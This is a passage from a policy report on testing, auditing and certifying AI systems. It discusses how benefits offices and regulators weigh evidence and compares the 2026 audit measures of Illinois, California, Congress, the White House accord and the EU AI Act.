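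An office can also use another agency's results. If a neighbouring county ran 5,000 cases on the same version, under the same rules, and found two harmful answers, the office should give those results nearly the full factor of 3. It should give them less if the neighbour's claimants ask different questions or its staff missed errors. The office should get the neighbour's records, not just its opinion of the product. It should also check whether recommendations from several counties are all based on the same pilot.

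M-25-22 ordered a central repository of tools, contract language and prices for AI purchases, but only federal executive agencies can use it, which makes sharing harder than it should be for other buyers. State governments or associations of counties could set up a similar repository that also includes test results. They would have to keep the test questions from vendors and replace some of them regularly to avoid contamination.

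If an office can't run the software for a test, it can use the fallback in M-25-22 and let the vendor run it under supervision. The office writes the questions and keeps the answer key, and one of its officers watches the run and leaves with the full record. The vendor will have seen the questions, so the office will need new ones for the next test.

Larger buyers can also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the leading AI developers in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. Small offices could never pay for such an audit, but they could read the published part of one. They would learn about the company behind the model, but the local assistant would remain untested.

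Even the smallest buyer therefore needs to do some testing. An office that can't spare 15 hours to mark 300 answers probably can't spare anyone to supervise the assistant once it is live, and it shouldn't let the assistant answer questions about entitlement.

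## How should regulators use each kind of evidence?

A county that buys a poor assistant can cancel the contract, but a regulator acts on behalf of people who never chose the system and may not know it exists. The regulator therefore has to decide what legal effect a test result, audit or certificate will have, as well as how much to trust it.

### What a pass can do in law

Evidence can have at least five legal effects. A disclosure rule only requires the developer to publish it. A trigger rule gives the regulator grounds to investigate after a bad result. A condition of release keeps a system off the market until it passes. A presumption of compliance means the regulator treats a system that has passed as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. Protection from liability limits what people can recover in court if the system harms them.

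Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI systems, ten of which have a serious fault. An evaluation fails seven of the faulty systems, but it also fails nine of the 90 sound ones. That leaves three faulty systems with a pass. These numbers are invented, but every real test makes both kinds of mistake, and their cost depends on the legal effect:

| Legal effect | The three faulty systems that pass | The nine sound systems that fail |
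|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Buyers see a good report and may check less | Buyers see a bad report and can ask why |
| Trigger for investigation | The regulator looks elsewhere | Developers spend time answering questions |
| Condition of release | They reach the public with official approval | The public waits for useful systems |
| Presumption of compliance | The regulator needs contrary evidence before it can act | Developers must prove compliance some other way |
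| Protection from liability | People they harm may get no compensation | Developers can still be sued |

Nine of the 16 systems that fail are sound. That matters a great deal if a failure blocks release, but little if it only starts an investigation, because investigators can sort the sound systems from the faulty ones. Let H be the harm that a faulty system would do on the market and C the loss to the public from holding back a sound one. Blocking all 16 prevents harm of 7H and causes a loss of 9C, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about 1.3 times C.

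If only one system in 100 were faulty, the same test would stop an average of 0.7 faulty systems and hold back 9.9 sound ones for every 100 tested. H would have to be more than 14 times C for the test to be worth requiring. Making the test a condition of release therefore makes most sense where the harm would be very large or the fault is common. A quick appeal process also helps, because it reduces C.

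Passing a faulty system does the most harm where the last two effects in the table apply, because the system is already in use and the people who might have challenged it have less power to do so.

### Which evidence suits which effect

A developer's own scores are suited to disclosure. The developer chose the test, and a clean result is weak evidence about rare harms, so regulators shouldn't grant legal relief for a good score. They can reasonably investigate after a bad score, but if they punish bad scores, developers will choose easier tests. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish every result from an agreed set of tests, and by penalising false statements more heavily than poor performance.

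Regulators can base a condition of release on independent validation if the evaluator tested the version the developer plans to release and the test can distinguish a dangerous system from an acceptable one. Where no such test exists, requiring validation would delay release without adding much safety.

A certificate can give regulators reason to presume that the matters it covers are in order. For example, a management-system certificate might justify fewer inspections of a vendor's record-keeping, but not fewer tests of its AI assistant's answers. Even this limited reliance is justified only if someone repeats a sample of the certifier's work.

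Regulators can use adoption to decide which companies to examine first, because a fault in a popular system affects more people. Some laws already place more duties on larger companies, without treating size as a sign of safety. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for AI developers with high revenue.

Evidence of production readiness is suited to deciding whether to permit a particular use. For example, when California barred Waymo from freeways, it let the service continue on surface streets. A regulator that approves uses separately can withdraw approval for one without stopping the others.

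### The measures of 2026

Most of the year's American measures concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They have reached very different stages:

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers | Signed on 6 July; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Sets up working groups to write standards for verifiers | Enacted |
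| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing for verifiers | Enacted; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Would have federally licensed verifiers audit large developers | Discussion draft, released on 4 June |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Would set national rules, including independent audits | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
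| White House accord | Commits six companies to outside audits | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Lets the European Commission evaluate models and order changes | Enforceable since 2 August |

### Illinois and the audit of a company's own promises

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already require these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither state requires an audit of whether they do what they published.

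The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires these audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition is far too narrow to cover a benefits assistant that costs thousands of claimants their money.

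The auditor must have technical expertise available and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports any material departures from the Act's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains the audit's methods.

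Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. Under the text, the emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, although Cooley's summary says the developer gives the state the audit report. The officials responsible for enforcement could therefore see little more than the public does unless they obtain the full report another way.

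The law treats the audit as a disclosure that may lead to an investigation, but doesn't require an auditor to approve a model before release. A developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could guide regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits.

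Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could pass an honest audit. The Act partly guards against this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which lets outsiders see whether the company has lowered its standards.

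Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with disclosure and whistleblower duties, but its duties on frameworks and audits do not start until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### California, Virginia and Congress

Illinois has ordered audits but set only general requirements for who can conduct them. California has started with rules for the auditors. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified on the California bills, describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* how they fit together. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it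 from offering or conducting an AI audit.

The register will make it possible to exclude dishonest auditors, but it could also exclude useful ones. If the state interprets "AI audit" broadly, a university group that wanted to test a hiring tool might have to register first.

Virginia has not decided whether to license IVOs. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to investigate and recommend licensing legislation. DLA Piper (2026) refers to the state's new study law by a different number, SB 384, and says officials will evaluate whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have.

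The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, it would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that audit large developers. The GW center compares the draft to the Consumer Product Safety Act because it treats AI as a product whose failures the market doesn't correct by itself.

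The draft would also override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and the override covered SB 315, Illinois could not require its first audits until mid-2030. Whether that would be a loss depends on how soon federal audits began. SB 315 itself lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

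Obernolte, Trahan and others have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

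### The White House accord

The quickest audits may come from an unenforceable two-page accord, signed on 29 September by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company first establishes controls on its models, including some to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

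The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

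Because of the order of these dates, an auditor that starts on time may spend its first month without an agreed minimum to check the controls against. Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish. None of the announced deadlines is for publishing their findings.

The best argument for the accord is speed, since it calls for auditors a year before Illinois does. It may also help create the audit firms and methods that a later law would need, and its text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California,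 as sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing". The accord gives the government no penalty to impose if a signatory hires no auditor by January.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission run its own tests of the most capable models. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Commission can ask for the provider's documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may get access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

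Under the Act, the provider doesn't choose the evaluator, which avoids one weakness of the Illinois scheme. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model, so a provider may go years without an evaluation. The two schemes could complement each other, with a regulator using routine audits to decide where to apply its stronger powers.

The maximum penalties also differ. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide revenue risks at most $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company.

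The AI Act also lets providers rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Following a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, as it does for high-risk systems. The Commission can still examine a model whose provider follows the code, so a wrong pass does less harm than it would if following the code ruled out further review.

### What to examine, and who should oversee the examiners

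Supporters of disclosure argue that governments don't yet know enough to prescribe much else. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of California's law, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under California's approach, companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and public bodies gain the power to verify it. The researchers don't think disclosure is enough, and they want the state to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

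Supporters of IVOs want verification sooner. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the organisation Fathom, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. It says that private verifiers could keep up with the technology better than a government department, and that a regulator could revoke the licence of one that did poor work. Fathom developed the IVO model, so it is not a neutral judge of it. The argument also depends on the regulator noticing poor work, which takes some of the expertise the government hoped to delegate.

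Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, since tests of a model can't reveal weak security or management. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead want certificates to depend on outcomes for the people a system serves. Those outcomes are more relevant evidence for the county, but they take longer to collect because they appear only once people use the system. Regulators therefore can't easily require an outcome-based certificate before first release, though they could require one for renewal.

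The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The funding would address a weakness of a register, which can list competent evaluators but leaves them dependent on developers for work.

Britain has put more emphasis on making AI assurance a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the case for professionalising it. In September 2025, the UK government announced plans for a group of outside experts and organisations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. Better training would ease the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it is unlikely to be enough to ensure honest reporting, since Gujarat's certified pollution auditors still filed false reports.

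The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, has set out eight conditions for effective assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Illinois law could be criticized for neglecting everyday harms, because it covers catastrophes, while most people's dealings with AI are more like a benefits claimant's.

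### Is it too early to require audits?

NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit requirement was "an impossible compliance burden" because no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for frontier safety. The enacted law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't create any for frontier safety.

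The Center for Democracy and Technology supports better assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks supports that view.

The lack of a mature science of catastrophic risk is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking what a company has done. An auditor can still find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether anyone senior read the results. METR had no official standard to apply when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and it still found that the main argument rested on a survey of 16 staff. Illinois mostly requires audits of what companies have done, and developers have until 2028 to prepare. If California's working groups finish in time, Illinois auditors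 could use their standards.

### Do weak audits do more harm than good?

People may be less careful with a company when they see that an auditor has approved it, even if the audit was poor. For example, visitors who were reassured by TRUSTe's privacy seal were worse off than those who ignored it.

Experience with New York City's hiring law only partly supports the common argument that publication will expose weak work. Outsiders did find faults in the published audits, but few employers published any, and the city's own checks caught very little.

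Illinois asks auditors to describe their methods and any departures by the company from the Act. This is far better than a seal of approval, as long as the redacted version leaves enough detail to be informative. The state could do more to prevent false comfort by requiring each published summary to begin with what the auditor did not examine.

### Will auditors serve the companies that pay them?

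Of all the objections, the one with the best evidence is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Gujarat's pollution audits were nearly useless until plants stopped doing this and someone began to check the auditors' readings. Illinois forbids the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as a fee that depends on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't require auditors to rotate or anyone to repeat their work.

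A register like California's would let the state remove a bad auditor, but that power would do little if nobody checked the auditors' work. Licensed IVOs that compete for clients could have the same problem, because developers would have a reason to prefer the most lenient one.

Illinois law already provides part of a solution by requiring large developers to pay the state agency a share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could extend this charge to cover audits and let the agency assign the auditors. The legislature would also have to fund a second team to repeat some of the work, since the Gujarat results came from all the reforms combined. At an AI company, this team could rerun a sample of the safety tests and interview a few of the same staff. It couldn't recheck every judgement, but the first auditor wouldn't know in advance which ones would be rechecked.

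### Will the cost shut out small firms?

The financial burden of a required audit depends on which developers the rule covers. METR's autumn work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time and covered one question. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size and a year of an expert's time cost $500,000, the audit would cost $2.5 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers and half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $5 million.

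Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both address the burden on small companies by reserving their heaviest duties for large ones. This largely solves the problem for frontier audits, though a small company that trains a dangerous model would escape them. The problem remains for ordinary products. If a state required every vendor of benefits software to obtain an expensive certificate, counties would likely have fewer vendors and pay higher prices. Rules for these products should depend more on the use than on the vendor's size, because a wrong decision harms a claimant just as much whoever sold the software. A small vendor could share the cost of testing with its customers, or limit its product to uses where mistakes do less harm.

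### Protection from liability

The hardest question is whether a certified developer should get some protection from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. The Transparency Coalition describes the enacted measure only as a process for writing standards and doesn't mention such a defence. The Illinois Act offers no protection. It creates no new right for individuals to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact, so a developer can still be held liable after a perfect audit.

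There is a serious argument for giving certified companies legal protection. Voluntary certification needs to offer companies something, and careful developers may decline an expensive inspection if it only produces documents for their opponents' lawyers. Cooley lists that as a risk of the Illinois audits. Clear standards might also be fairer than leaving each jury to decide what a reasonable AI developer would have done. Lawsuits also do less to deter the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has, so prior inspection may be more useful than the right to sue in those cases.

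The difficulty is that protection also weakens the reason to do anything that the certificate doesn't require. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost a developer $4 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents an expected $10 million of harm, so it is well worth having. If s is the share of the loss that the developer would have to pay, it will save money by adding the safeguard only if

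s × $10 million > $4 million

A developer that is liable for all harm has good reason to add a safeguard if it costs less than the $10 million in liability it is expected to save. If certification removes 70% of the liability, the expected saving falls to $3 million. If the safeguard costs more than that, the developer is better off leaving it out, and certification would have made the system more dangerous unless the certifier required the safeguard.

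Any developer that gets the certificate also gets the protection, even if it is careless. Suppose 50 careful and 50 careless developers apply. A scheme that passes 90% of the careful developers and 60% of the careless ones would protect 75 developers, of which 30 (40%) would be careless. If the scheme passed only 10% of the careless ones, it would protect 50 developers, of which five (10%) would be careless.

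Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues also quote, calls for robust legal liability alongside regulation. For now, the evidence favours keeping liability as it is. The harm from removing it is easy to foresee, while the safety benefit depends on certificates that nobody has yet tested against results in use. Legislators can encourage certification with less risky rewards, such as fewer routine inspections or easier access to public contracts.

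If certificates build a good record, a presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity. A court would start by assuming that a certified developer had been careful, but an injured person could still prove otherwise. The presumption should cover only the version and the type of harm that the certifier tested, and it should end if the developer hid relevant information. The injured person would also need access to the full audit report, because most of the evidence of carelessness would be in the developer's files.

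The benefits case shows why the scope has to be so narrow. If a management-system certificate protected the vendor from lawsuits over the assistant's answers, a claimant who lost three months of housing support because the assistant gave a wrong deadline would have to bear the loss.
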